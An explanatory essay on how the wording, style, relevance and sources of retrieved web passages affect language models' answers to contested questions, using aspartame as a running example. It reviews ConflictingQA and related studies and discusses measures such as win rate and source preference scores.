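# How the Wording and Style of Search Results Affect Language Models' Answers to Contested Questions

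## How a model answers a contested question from search results

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, and many of these systems now search the web before they answer. They copy passages from web pages into the model's input, and the model generates an answer from that input. This is fairly straightforward when the pages agree. On a contested question, meaning one on which credible or widely read web pages support opposing answers, the model has to work from conflicting passages, and their wording and style may affect which answer it gives.

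Many people read answers that models write from search results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% use them for medical advice. The last two figures are only a rough guide, because a chatbot can also answer without searching. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, according to the University of Oxford. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations with search-connected models and classed only 19.3% of the prompts as factual lookup. The rest asked for analysis, recommendations, a synthesis of several sources and the like, where pages can differ more.

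### One question, two pages

One contested question is whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener common in diet drinks, is linked to cancer. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) includes excerpts from two web pages on this question, taken from ConflictingQA, the paper's collection of contested questions with real pages on both sides. Wan and colleagues label a Medical News Today article headlined "Artificial sweeteners linked with a 13% higher risk of cancer" as "yes" and a June 2023 Reuters story as "no". The label is the page's stance, which is the side of the question that a document or an answer supports.

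Both pages rely on the same French study. Medical News Today put the link in its headline, gave the percentage, and quoted a biology professor on why the finding mattered. Reuters mentioned the study briefly, far down a story about something else, writing that people who consumed more sweeteners had "a slightly higher cancer risk" but that the study could not prove aspartame was the cause. Neither outlet misreported anything. Inserm, the French research institute that announced the study, wrote in its press release, *Artificial Sweeteners* (2022), that an analysis of 102,865 adults "suggest[s] a link" and that other large studies would need to confirm it.

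### From the question to the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a query and places them in the model's input before the model answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes of this kind (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*). Wan and colleagues built a simple version for their experiments and described every step, so it is a convenient example.

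The system begins by rewriting the question as search queries. For "is aspartame safe?", a model produced two opposed queries, "Aspartame is safe. Aspartame isn't harmful." and the reverse. The system also put quotation marks around any word that the rewriting left unchanged, such as "aspartame", to tell the search engine to match it exactly. The wording of the queries affects which pages look like good matches, but the effect is limited. The two opposed queries returned many of the same pages, and a search for "aspartame is safe" still brought up pages arguing that it isn't.

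The search engine then ranks pages for the query. It compares the query with the words on each page, but it also weighs signals unrelated to wording, such as links from other sites. Wan and colleagues took the top 20 Google results for each query because results further down were much less relevant. A page that ranks too low to be included has no effect on the answer, however well written it is.

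Most web pages are longer than the text a system passes on, so it has to choose a passage from each. Wan and colleagues stripped each page to plain text and cut it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a new window starting every 256 tokens. A second, smaller model then turned the question and each window into vectors, which are long lists of numbers meant to capture meaning. Each window's score was the dot product of its vector and the question's, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The system kept only the highest-scoring window from each page, and dropped the page entirely if that window scored below 95.

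Wording has its most direct effect at this step, because the score depends only on the text of the question and the text of the window. This step can also change what a page seems to support. The full Reuters story, which the Utah broadcaster KSL republished as *Aspartame to be declared a possible carcinogen by WHO's cancer research agency*, opens with the news that an arm of the World Health Organization was about to list aspartame as a possible carcinogen. Someone given only the first few paragraphs could easily label the story "yes". The industry's objections, the caveat about the French study and a reminder that regulators around the world permit the sweetener appear much further down. The story is more than 800 words long, while the average passage in ConflictingQA has 365. The label "no" therefore applies only to the passage used, and another passage from the same story might have been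 labeled "yes".

Short excerpts can appear to disagree when the full pages do not. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, Google's automatic snippets for the query "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car.

The system then assembles the model's input, and designs differ in how much they include about each source. Wan and colleagues gave the model two passages, one for each side, as plain text without web address, date or page heading. Cattan and colleagues supplied an average of 9.2 results per query, each with its address, title, Google snippet and passage, plus the publication date where they had one. A model given only plain text can identify the source only from the passage itself, while the fuller input also includes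 addresses such as "reuters.com" or "fda.gov".

In the final step, the model answers the question. Wan and colleagues asked for only a yes or no and instructed the model to use only the information in the passages. Live search products usually write a summary with citations. This gives wording another way to affect the answer, because the summary may keep or drop a page's "might" and "appears to". Many newer systems also use reasoning models, which generate reasoning text before the answer. Miroyan and colleagues found such models re-ranking the retrieved sources and filtering out irrelevant ones in that text. In effect, these systems select passages twice, and the reasons for the second selection are harder to inspect than a dot product because it happens inside the model.

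### What the model already held

A model's training data usually includes many discussions of a popular controversy. The model's prior answer is the answer it gives, or the probability it assigns, before it sees any documents. Measuring a page's effect requires knowing this prior answer. For example, if a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 with no documents and 0.6 after two passages about aspartame, the passages raised the probability by 0.3. If the model had started at 0.6, its final answer would be the same, but the passages would have had no effect on that probability.

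Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" both for a disagreement between documents in the input and for one between a document and the model's prior answer. The disagreement between Medical News Today and Reuters is the first kind. A model with a prior answer of "no" that receives only the Medical News Today passage faces the second. Cattan and colleagues distinguish the two and study the first. Conflicts with the prior answer have been studied for longer, and according to Wan and colleagues, that earlier work found models largely receptive to the retrieved text. But it mostly used uncontroversial trivia and trusted passages from sources such as Wikipedia, and it isn't obvious that the finding applies to questions on which web sources disagree. The instruction to use only the passages was an attempt to stop the prior answer from affecting the response. It probably helps, but it can't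 guarantee that what the model learned in training has no effect.

### Kinds of contested question

Pages disagree for different reasons, and what counts as a good answer depends on the reason.

The question of whether aspartame causes cancer is contested mainly because the evidence is disputed. *Aspartame and Human Health*, a review, gives the French study's hazard ratio for aspartame as 1.15, which means that cancer occurred at a rate about 15% higher among people with a higher intake. *The association of artificial sweeteners intake and risk of cancer*, an analysis that pools earlier pooled analyses, gives a risk ratio of 0.99 for artificial sweeteners as a group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.01, which means it found no detectable association with cancer overall. The second figure isn't specific to aspartame, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but they could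 lead a reader to different conclusions. More and better data could in principle settle the question.

Another ConflictingQA question, "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", is a matter of opinion that no data would settle. Cattan and colleagues put opinion and disputed research in one class because both call for a neutral account of the debate. A study of wording could reasonably separate them, because a scientist's "may" can indicate how strong the data are, whereas "may" in an essay on human nature reveals more about the essayist. A model may therefore be right to give the scientist's "may" some weight.

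Other questions are underspecified. For the question "Are coral snakes found in Africa?", ConflictingQA includes one page that places Old World coral snakes in Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia, and another that places coral snakes along the southern US coastal plains, from North Carolina to Louisiana. Both pages are right, but they describe different snakes, so a model would be wrong to choose one over the other for any reason. Cattan and colleagues suggest testing whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. If so, the system should combine them rather than present them as opposing views. It could also ask the user which snakes they mean.

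Some questions have answers that changed over time. On whether Florida panthers are on the brink of extinction, one ConflictingQA passage describes plummeting numbers and another reports a recovery. A system should normally prefer the more recent page, but it needs dates to do so. In the plain-text design, the best clue to a page's age was often a word like "now", which also appears in outdated pages.

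Search results may also contain outright misinformation, though Cattan and colleagues' annotators found it for only 5 of 458 queries. The researchers suspect that search engines keep most of it out of the top ten results. They picked the queries from existing collections, so the figure is not an estimate of how common misinformation is in everyday searches.

Some real questions fall into more than one class, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. "Linked" may refer to an association in a set of health records or to a danger at the amounts people drink. The American Cancer Society's *Aspartame and Cancer Risk* explains that two expert bodies connected to the World Health Organization addressed different questions in 2023. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) grades the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, and it classed aspartame as "possibly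 carcinogenic". The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) considers how likely harm is at real levels of consumption, and it found the evidence of an association "not convincing". These findings are compatible. The Reuters story appeared two weeks before either of them and treats the listing as still to come, so it is also slightly out of date. A fair part of the apparent scientific dispute about aspartame therefore comes from the ambiguity of "linked" and the different dates of the sources.

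### Content, wording and source

A passage can affect a model's answer through its content (the claims and evidence in it), its wording (how the author phrases them) and its source (who is speaking, according to the text or its labels). It is hard to find real texts that differ in only one of these.

Two accounts of IARC's classification of aspartame differ mostly in wording. The World Cancer Research Fund's *Aspartame and cancer* opens by explaining that "possibly carcinogenic" means aspartame "may cause cancer". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Aspartame and Other Sweeteners in Food*, states that the same label "does not mean that aspartame is actually linked to cancer". A system given only those sentences would assign them opposite stances. But the cancer charity also calls the evidence for a direct link "not strong", and both organisations consider ordinary consumption a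 minor concern at most. The content still differs somewhat, because the FDA adds that it disagrees with IARC's interpretation of the studies.

A cut to the Reuters story changes only what readers know about a source. The story quotes an official of the International Sweeteners Association dismissing the IARC review, and mentions that the association's members include Mars Wrigley, a Coca-Cola unit and Cargill. The shortened excerpt that Wan and colleagues print keeps the criticism word for word but omits the list of members, so readers lose a good reason to discount it.

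More often, the speaker, the claim and the facts all change at once. On its own page, the FDA disputes whether the studies support IARC's classification of aspartame. Live Science's *No, aspartame is not a 'possible carcinogen,' FDA says* turns this into a flat denial that aspartame is a possible carcinogen. It also explains the FDA's "approved conditions" with a daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is JECFA's limit; the FDA's is 50.

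Editing passages deliberately doesn't easily isolate the effect of style either. To find out what sways a model, Wan and colleagues had another model revise passages, for instance by adding scientific references or other information, or by rewriting the text in technical language. They group these as changes of style. But a new reference also adds the claim that a study supports the point, and it makes the author look like a researcher, while technical language hints at a particular kind of writer. If the answer changes after such an edit, the cause could be the style, the content or the apparent author. Swapping a single word doesn't fully solve the problem, because "aspartame may cause cancer" and "aspartame causes cancer" are different claims, and a model that treats them differently could be responding to the content. Source names are easier to isolate because an experimenter can replace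 "FDA" with "International Sweeteners Association" above an otherwise identical paragraph.

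## Measuring how far a text moves an answer

Researchers measure a passage's effect against the model's prior answer or against other baselines. Three papers on this subject each define their own measure with a different baseline, so a 0.6 on one can't be compared with a 0.6 on another.

### Win rate

The win rate is the share of pairings with opposing documents in which the model's answer matches a given document's stance. Wan and colleagues calculate it from a model's yes/no answers to their pairs of opposing passages. For a "yes" passage p and the set N of "no" passages on the same question:

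win rate of p = (number of passages in N against which the model answers "yes") ÷ (number of passages in N)

The notation just before this formula mistakenly takes both passages from the "yes" set, but the "no" passage should come from the "no" set, as it does in the formula. Wan and colleagues run each pair in both orders and keep only passages with at least five opposing passages.

In an invented example, a model reads a passage linking aspartame to cancer alongside each of five passages that deny the link. It sees each pair in both orders, which makes ten runs. The model answers "yes" in both orders for three pairs, in one order for the fourth, and in neither order for the fifth. The passage linking aspartame to cancer therefore has a win rate of 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7.

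A passage's win rate depends on the opposing passages, and would probably be higher against five weaker ones. It also depends on the model's bias toward one answer. If a model answered "yes" regardless of the passages it was given, every "yes" passage would have a win rate of 1 and every "no" passage a win rate of 0. To address this, Wan and colleagues balanced the data for their correlations so that each answer to a question had as many convincing passages as unconvincing ones.

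### Context-following rate

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measure whether a model gives up something it already knew. They put a false statement in front of a question, for example that London is the capital of France, and vary how the statement is phrased. They then ask separately whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. The model follows the context if it answers yes to London and no to Paris, and it follows its memory if it gives the opposite pair of answers. Writing C for the number of cases of following the context and M for the number of cases of following memory:

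context-following rate = C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose a model reads 100 false statements introduced by "I've heard that". It follows the context 45 times, follows its memory 30 times, and gives an inconsistent pair of answers 25 times. The rate is 45 ÷ (45 + 30), or 0.60. This calculation excludes the 25 inconsistent pairs, so two phrasings can have the same rate even if one produces inconsistent answers far more often.

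Du and colleagues built every statement in the test from templates, and all of them are false. A low rate is therefore good, because it means the model resisted an error. Contested questions often have no agreed wrong answer to resist, and a model that keeps its answer about Paris might still easily change its answer about aspartame.

### Source preference score

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measure how much an answer's probability changes when they add the names of sources. The model sees two tables about the same fictional person or thing, identical except for one detail such as a date of birth, and has to choose between answers A and B. In one run neither table has a source. In another run, a government registry might appear above table A and a social media user above table B. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the researchers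 can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, and they rescale the two to add up to 1. Then:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

In an invented example, the model gives "A" a raw probability of 0.36 and "B" 0.54 without sources. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.40 and 0.60. With the registry above table A and the social media user above table B, the rescaled probability of "A" rises to 0.55. The source preference score is 0.15 in favour of the registry.

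A positive score shows that the registry helped A more than the user helped B, but not how large either effect was. To measure the effects separately, Schuster and colleagues also compared each kind of source with a table marked "No source available". They averaged the scores over 7,440 pairs of tables.

### Answers and probabilities

If the sources had raised the probability of "A" only from 0.40 to 0.48, the model would still have answered B, and a count of answers would have shown no effect. A much smaller rise, from 0.49 to 0.51, would have changed the answer. The win rate has this weakness because it records only which answer was more likely, even though Wan and colleagues had token probabilities for the open models they tested.

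Counting a model's answers can miss changes in the probabilities behind them. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) gave models ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. Its position had no clear effect on the models' ratings, but it did affect the probabilities of those ratings, and the negative review had the most influence when it came first or last. The simplest version of their measure is the change in a chosen answer's probability when a text is added, which is nearly the same as the source preference score. An earlier measure, from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), captured only the size of the change in the probabilities, so a high score could mean a move towards either side.

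Differences in probability have a problem of their own, which is that they depend on where the model started. A model that is already 95% sure of "yes" can't gain ten points. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, get around this by using odds, p ÷ (1 − p), in place of probabilities. Their measure is the weight of evidence:

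weight of evidence = log(odds after the text) − log(odds before it)

A text that moves a model's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by 1.5. A text that moves it from 0.90 to 0.93 multiplies the odds by almost the same amount, so the two texts have about the same weight, even though the first changes the probability about three times as much. For contested questions, I think the change in odds is a better measure than the change in probability, because models often give quite different answers before they read the text.

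Researchers can't always get token probabilities from commercial models, so some ask the model to write down a probability instead. These written probabilities are much coarser. Igoe and colleagues collected 13,056 probabilities from each model, and the models that wrote theirs out used fewer than 100 distinct values. Rounding could therefore hide a real effect of changing "causes" to "may cause". They also found that every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, overreacted to new evidence, so a large shift doesn't prove that the text justified one.

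### Real pages and edited pages

There are two ways to look for the features of a text that matter. One is to check which features of real pages correlate with a high score. Wan and colleagues did this for six features, including readability, positive sentiment and the longest run of words that a passage shares with the question. Their passages came from a search engine, so a correlation shows which kinds of page tend to score high in practice, but it can't establish why. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. If the negative texts in a collection also have more typos, comparing them with the positive texts measures the effect of typos too. The comparison could then show a large effect of sentiment on a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment.

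The sample can also be very small. Wan and colleagues' correlations are based on 242 passages for LLaMA-2 but only 38 for GPT-4, so the lack of a correlation for GPT-4 is weak evidence that none exists.

The other way is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of a document to see whether the answer changes. This can establish a cause if the edit changes only that feature. Wan and colleagues print one of their rewrites, of a passage about landline telephones, which was meant to change only how objective the text sounded. The rewrite is little more than half as long as the original excerpt. It also drops the advice to verify strange requests by landline and adds a reason for thinking landlines secure, that hackers have targeted them less. If the win rate fell after an edit like this, I would hesitate to attribute the fall to the objective tone.

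Reber and colleagues correct for the side effects of rewriting by rewriting twice. A model rewrites a cautious passage as a confident one, then rewrites the confident version as a cautious one, and the researchers compare the two rewrites rather than using the original. If the rewriting model always fixes typos, both versions have their typos fixed, so this doesn't affect the comparison. The method works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. The second condition is plausible for a reward model's numerical score but less so for yes/no answers, where fixing a typo might matter only when the answering model is close to switching its answer.

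Researchers can also avoid rewriting altogether. Du and colleagues insert the same fact into fixed templates, ten for each of 19 ways of expressing a belief, and Schuster and colleagues use tables, which have no prose style to vary. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses artificial problems for which the correct shift can be calculated. A paraphrase of an earlier report should have exactly the same effect as a word-for-word copy, and for two of the models, Opus and Sol, the difference was at most 0.0006. So wording can have almost no effect, at least when the problem is artificial and the paraphrase comes from a template. The drawback of all these designs is that nobody searching the web for information about aspartame, for example, would find such texts.

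### Controls

The most familiar problem is position bias, the tendency to favour a document or answer option because of its place in the input. Running each comparison in both orders keeps this bias from favouring one side, but the bias still makes real preferences harder to detect. If a model always sided with the first passage, every passage would have a win rate of 0.5, and style would appear to have no effect. Schuster and colleagues found strong position bias in many of their 13 models, and the models with more of it tended to show weaker source preferences. They conclude that they probably underestimated those preferences.

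A bias towards the word "yes" or "no" is easier to overlook. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures it by asking about the same action in two ways, whether it was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of them, so:

yes/no bias = P(yes to "wrong") + P(yes to "acceptable") − 1

When a user pressured the model, this bias moved towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and type of pressure, and towards "yes" in 9. Du and colleagues' paired questions also guard against this bias. Wan and colleagues asked each question in only one form and edited only the "yes" passages, so an edit that made a model more likely to say "no" to any question would appear to have made the passage less convincing.

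The prompt's instructions also matter because they can reveal what the researchers are looking for. Schuster and colleagues mention in their standard instruction that the tables come from sources. When they removed every such hint, the overall ranking of source types stayed the same, but the advantage of having any source shrank.

Any edit changes a passage slightly, so researchers need a baseline edit that shouldn't affect the answer. Wan and colleagues added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of each passage and compared all their other edits with that. Schuster and colleagues checked whether models favoured a newspaper with a large circulation merely because a large number appeared beside its name. When they relabelled the number as an article ID, the preference disappeared.

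Studies also need to control for what the model already believed, and these papers do so in different ways. Du and colleagues kept only facts that a model got right in both forms of the question before reading anything, and dropped two of their 18 models for knowing under 10% of the facts. Schuster and colleagues invented the people and things in their tables so that the models couldn't have prior knowledge of them, and checked that the models chose the altered details about half the time when no source was given. Wan and colleagues paired each passage with a dummy that read "This website has no text" and discarded the passage if the model's answer didn't match the passage's label. This catches labelling mistakes, but it must also remove some passages that failed to persuade the model even with no opposing passage, so the least convincing pages may be missing from the data.

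All three measures normally force a choice. In Schuster and colleagues' basic test, which presents two equally plausible tables and no sources, the sensible response is that the question can't be answered. When they added the option "Can't be answered", its average probability was low for most models, but it ranged from 0.2% for two of them to 59.4% for another. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the kinds of source as they had before, so the forced choice hadn't created the preferences. Forcing a choice does, however, make the preferences look more decisive than they are in models that would often abstain if given the option.

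### Asking the model what persuaded it

Asking a model which passage it finds convincing would take much less computation than measuring win rates. Wan and colleagues tried this by having models rate single passages from 1 to 5, but the ratings barely tracked the win rates. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt asked how credible the source was. A person might well call a page credible and still side with another page that answers the question more directly.

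Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked a question closer to what he measured. On 200 contested questions, Llama-3.1-70B read a set of documents and named the one whose removal would have the most impact. Naphade then removed each document in turn and recorded the change:

influence of document j = |P(yes without j) − P(yes with all documents)|

The model correctly named the most influential document on 26% of the questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents. Some of its errors may come from how influence was measured. If two documents make the same point, removing either one changes little, so neither looks influential. This model's answers also changed very little in response to documents in general, and when all the differences are tiny, the largest may be partly noise.

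Stated preferences about sources are a better guide to behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, across 15 contrasts, and compared the replies with the source preference scores. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour and was stronger. In 38 cases, about one in five, it was reversed. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured younger people over older ones when resolving a conflict, but older people when asked. Asking a model is therefore a fair guide to which source it will favour, but a poor guide to how strongly.

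None of these models is recent, and newer ones may report on themselves more accurately. Training might also help. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines good self-attribution as naming a piece of outside information if and only if the answer depends on it, and tests this by removing the information. It then trains models on the results to improve their attributions. But this training still requires the kind of measurement that self-reports might have replaced.

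### Long answers

Search assistants rarely answer a question about aspartame with a bare "no". An assistant might first write that there is no good evidence of harm at normal levels, then read one more page and add the French study's finding of a slightly higher cancer rate among heavy consumers. Both answers count as "no", so the extra page's win rate is zero. But the added sentence might matter a great deal to someone who drinks two litres of diet cola a day.

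A forced choice may also err in the other direction, by revealing a lean that a longer answer would never express. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced, and reports that earlier studies disagree about whether forced choice exaggerates or shrinks such leanings. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that constrained formats shrank some effects more than others, so no single correction would convert one kind of result into the other. Probabilities don't solve this either because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, their score needs a finite list of possible answers, which free text doesn't have.

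One alternative is to grade the whole answer. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) has two language models score each response from −4, strong backing for one side, to +4, strong backing for the other. The scoring is blind to which model wrote the response and which condition it came from. On a scale like this, the added sentence about the French study would change the score, even if only slightly. A score of 0 would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either a careful account of both sides or an answer that avoids the question.

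*The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025), a study of search-enabled models, separates those two by labelling each answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear and separately recording whether it acknowledges counterarguments. A language model again assigns the labels. The researchers checked 500 of them by hand and report high agreement, but give no formal statistic. The check is especially important here because a judge model sensitive to hedges and tone could record a change in wording as a change in position.

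## Relevance to the question, and how human readers differ

Relevance is how closely a text matches the question in words or meaning, whatever its quality as evidence. Wan and colleagues concluded that relevance influenced which of two passages a model sided with far more than style did, and that models differ from people in this way. Their evidence about models comes from the ConflictingQA experiments, which included no human readers, so they relied on older research for the comparison with people.

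### Building ConflictingQA

The researchers needed yes/no questions with a clear meaning and real web pages supporting each answer. They had GPT-4 list subject categories, such as robotics and oncology, and then write questions for each one. The prompt asked for "trivia-style questions" with disputed answers and gave eight examples, including "Is red-wine good for the heart?" and "Did Coca-Cola Ever Contain Cocaine?" Working category by category kept the questions varied, from "Can nuclear power solve climate change?" to "Does longer website content rank better on Google?" Because a model wrote the questions, they may differ from the ones people type into a search engine, and some are closer to trivia than to public controversy.

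The two opposed Google searches for a question each returned pages from both sides, so two models labelled each text. Claude Instant judged how the author would answer the question, or whether the text was irrelevant. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and then answered the question from the text alone, or replied that it lacked enough information. The researchers kept a text only if the two models agreed. This probably removed many pages that weigh both sides, so the pages in ConflictingQA are likely to take a clearer stance than those in an ordinary search.

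At least one printed example still looks mislabeled. For "Are artificial sweeteners safe for diabetics?", Wan and colleagues list a passage linking erythritol to heart attacks as affirmative and one saying diabetics can safely consume xylitol as negative. This may only be an error in the table. The two passages also concern different sweeteners, so neither really answers the question about artificial sweeteners in general.

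The collection for LLaMA-2 contained 238 questions and 2,208 passages, one from each page. A win rate requires at least five opponents, and 912 passages had that many, with an average of 6.54 comparisons per passage. A typical win rate therefore comes from six or seven opponents, each compared in both orders, so a single changed answer moves it by seven or eight percentage points. Passages from .com addresses outnumbered those from .gov and .edu addresses combined by more than four to one.

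Five models, all from 2023, answered the questions. The researchers compared the probabilities that three small open models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5 and WizardLM 1.2) gave to "yes" and "no". They told the two commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, to reply with one word. Claude Instant also helped label the passages and later made most of the edits. It might have favoured its own prose, but that couldn't explain the results for the other four models.

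### Features that went with a high win rate

Wan and colleagues checked six features of the unedited passages against their win rates. Four of them describe the prose:

- Readability is a Flesch-Kincaid score, which depends on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word.
- Vocabulary is the number of different words, counting forms such as "study" and "studies" as one.
- Sentiment is the probability that a small language model assigns to the passage being positive.
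- Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text.

Perplexity has a simple formula:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

If GPT-2 gave every token in a passage a probability of 1/20, the passage would have a perplexity of 20. Smooth, conventional prose has a lower perplexity than garbled or unusual text.

The other two features describe relevance. One is word overlap, the longest run of words that the passage shares with the question. The other is embedding similarity, the same dot product that the system used to choose passages.

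Readability and vocabulary did not correlate with the win rate in any of the five models. Passages with positive sentiment or low perplexity did slightly better, though how much better varied by model. Word overlap correlated positively but weakly with the win rate, while embedding similarity had a strong positive correlation in every model except GPT-4.

The exception could matter a lot, because GPT-4 was the most capable of the five models and the closest to what people use now. But GPT-4's sample had only 38 passages, which could easily be too few to detect a true correlation of 0.3.

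For the other four models, the correlation would probably be stronger among unfiltered pages. Every passage had already reached Google's top 20 and passed the dot-product cut-off of 95, so the passages varied little in relevance and none was far off the subject. It is less clear what the similarity score measures. A passage whose vector lies close to "is aspartame linked to cancer" may answer the question outright, while a passage with a lower score may mention cancer only in passing. A model that favors the higher-scoring passage therefore isn't necessarily responding only to matching words.

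### Ten edits

To test whether relevance raises the win rate, Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" passages in ten ways. Claude Instant made eight of the edits from written instructions, and the other two added fixed text. The researchers intended four edits to raise relevance and six to change style. The last column of the table gives the average length of the longest run of words that an edited passage shares with the question.

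| Edit | Change to the passage | Shared run of words |
|---|---|---|
| *Relevance* | | |
| Question prefix | Opens with "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself | 6.89 |
| Relevance rewrite | Emphasises sentences that answer the question and adds many keywords | 5.08 |
| Single sentence | Adds one sentence that makes the stance obvious | 3.64 |
| Keyword stuffing | Adds sentences containing keywords related to the question | 2.47 |
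| *Style* | | |
| More information | Adds six sentences on the general topic but not on the question | 2.46 |
| Contact details | Adds a fictitious author's name and phone number at the end | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Works references to scientific sources into the text | 2.38 |
| Confident rewrite | Makes every sentence clear, unambiguous and extremely confident | 2.17 |
| Objective rewrite | Makes the text sound more objective | 2.15 |
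| Technical rewrite | Uses technical language | 1.97 |

The relevance edits raised win rates substantially compared with the control edit, "Thanks for reading!". The style edits, such as adding references or adopting an objective or technical tone, had either no clear effect or a negative one.

The most surprising result is that the question prefix substantially improved the win rate. The prefix adds no evidence, takes no side, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged.

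### Whether the models over-relied on relevance

Wan and colleagues interpret these results to mean that language models rely too much on relevance and neglect style. The instructions for the edits give several reasons to be more cautious.

Two of the relevance edits also made the stance clearer. The single sentence, by design, asserts the answer once more. For the question of whether producing bottled water uses more water than the bottle contains, the example sentence states that producing one bottle "uses more water than the bottle contains". For the relevance rewrite, Claude Instant was told to emphasise sentences that answer the question. If these passages won more often, the models may have responded to a plainer claim rather than to a closer match with the question.

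Some of the style edits gave the models little reason to change their answers. One edit added six sentences of information that, according to its instructions, "should not influence the answer". In the printed example, a passage about praying mantises gains a sentence about their camouflage. A careful person would ignore such additions too, so this edit can't show that models undervalue informative pages. The references have a similar problem. Claude Instant had to add them without changing the content or consulting any sources, so it presumably invented them or added real ones that were only loosely relevant. It would be sensible to discount them, although the models of 2023 probably didn't detect the problem.

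Adding contact details leaves the original passage intact, so its shared-word figure of 2.41 should be close to the figure for unedited text. The confident, objective and technical rewrites all score lower, which means they removed some of the question's wording. If relevance matters as much as the study suggests, this loss alone could have lowered the win rate and hidden any benefit from the new tone. Keyword stuffing scored only 2.47, practically the same as adding information unrelated to the question. Longer shared phrases therefore can't explain much of any gain from keyword stuffing, though scattered keywords might.

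The models also had little else to judge the passages by, because the prompt identified them only as "Website 1" and "Website 2". Under those conditions it is reasonable to prefer the passage that addresses the question more directly, and people given the same anonymous extracts might well do the same. Calling this over-reliance requires some idea of how much weight relevance deserves, which the study doesn't provide.

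The effect of the prefix is harder to dismiss, because the prefix seems to contain nothing that should persuade anyone. But it may have helped the models understand a passage. The system cuts its windows from the middle of pages, and a window that begins "It raises the risk by 13%" makes more sense after a sentence naming the subject. A comparison with a neutral heading such as "This text is about aspartame" could have tested this explanation. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence that adding a simple prefix can change an answer, but weaker evidence of why.

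### Questions that lean one way

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) raise a different objection, that ConflictingQA's questions aren't worded neutrally. Models tend to agree with a view that the prompt implies, so a slanted question can affect the answer before any evidence does. Their 18 examples include "Is Comic Sans a unprofessional font?" and "Is Affirmative Action a form of reverse discrimination?" The second takes its key phrase from one side of the debate. Others, such as "Has water been found on the Moon?", lean much less, if at all.

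In their own tests, Triedman and Shmatikov had a model turn each question into an issue and two opposed positions. "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between "a vegetarian diet is beneficial" and "a vegetarian diet is not beneficial". They used six templates, half of which put the positions in the opposite order. They acknowledge that this format makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because real users often ask slanted questions.

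The objection only slightly weakens the results for most of the ConflictingQA edits. The question is the same before and after an edit, so a constant lean towards "yes" largely cancels out when the researchers compare the two win rates. The objection matters more for the prefix, which repeats the question inside the prompt. If a second copy of a leading question makes a model more inclined to say "yes", the prefix would appear to make a "yes" passage more convincing. Putting the same prefix above the "no" passage would separate the two explanations. The answers should move towards "no" if relevance is responsible, and towards "yes" if the leading question is.

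### Evidence from later studies

No one seems to have published a rerun of the ten edits on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to a replication is *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), which measured how much models used the evidence they were given. On DRUID, a collection of real-world claims with evidence, it found only low correlations between how much models used the evidence and how similar the evidence was to the claim. It attributes the stronger effects in earlier work to controlled, artificial conflicts, and suggests that combinations of features may predict the use of evidence better than any single feature.

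That explanation doesn't fully account for ConflictingQA, which also used real web pages. The results may also differ because ConflictingQA set two passages directly against each other, so a small advantage in relevance could decide the answer. The two studies agree about references. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found a low correlation, on both of its datasets, between whether evidence referred to an outside source and whether models used it.

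Researchers still treat relevance as a likely influence. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes high similarity between query and text as a shortcut that models often exploit, citing studies from 2023 and 2025. One of its measures of similarity is the Jaccard score:

Jaccard similarity = (number of different words in both texts) ÷ (number of different words in either text)

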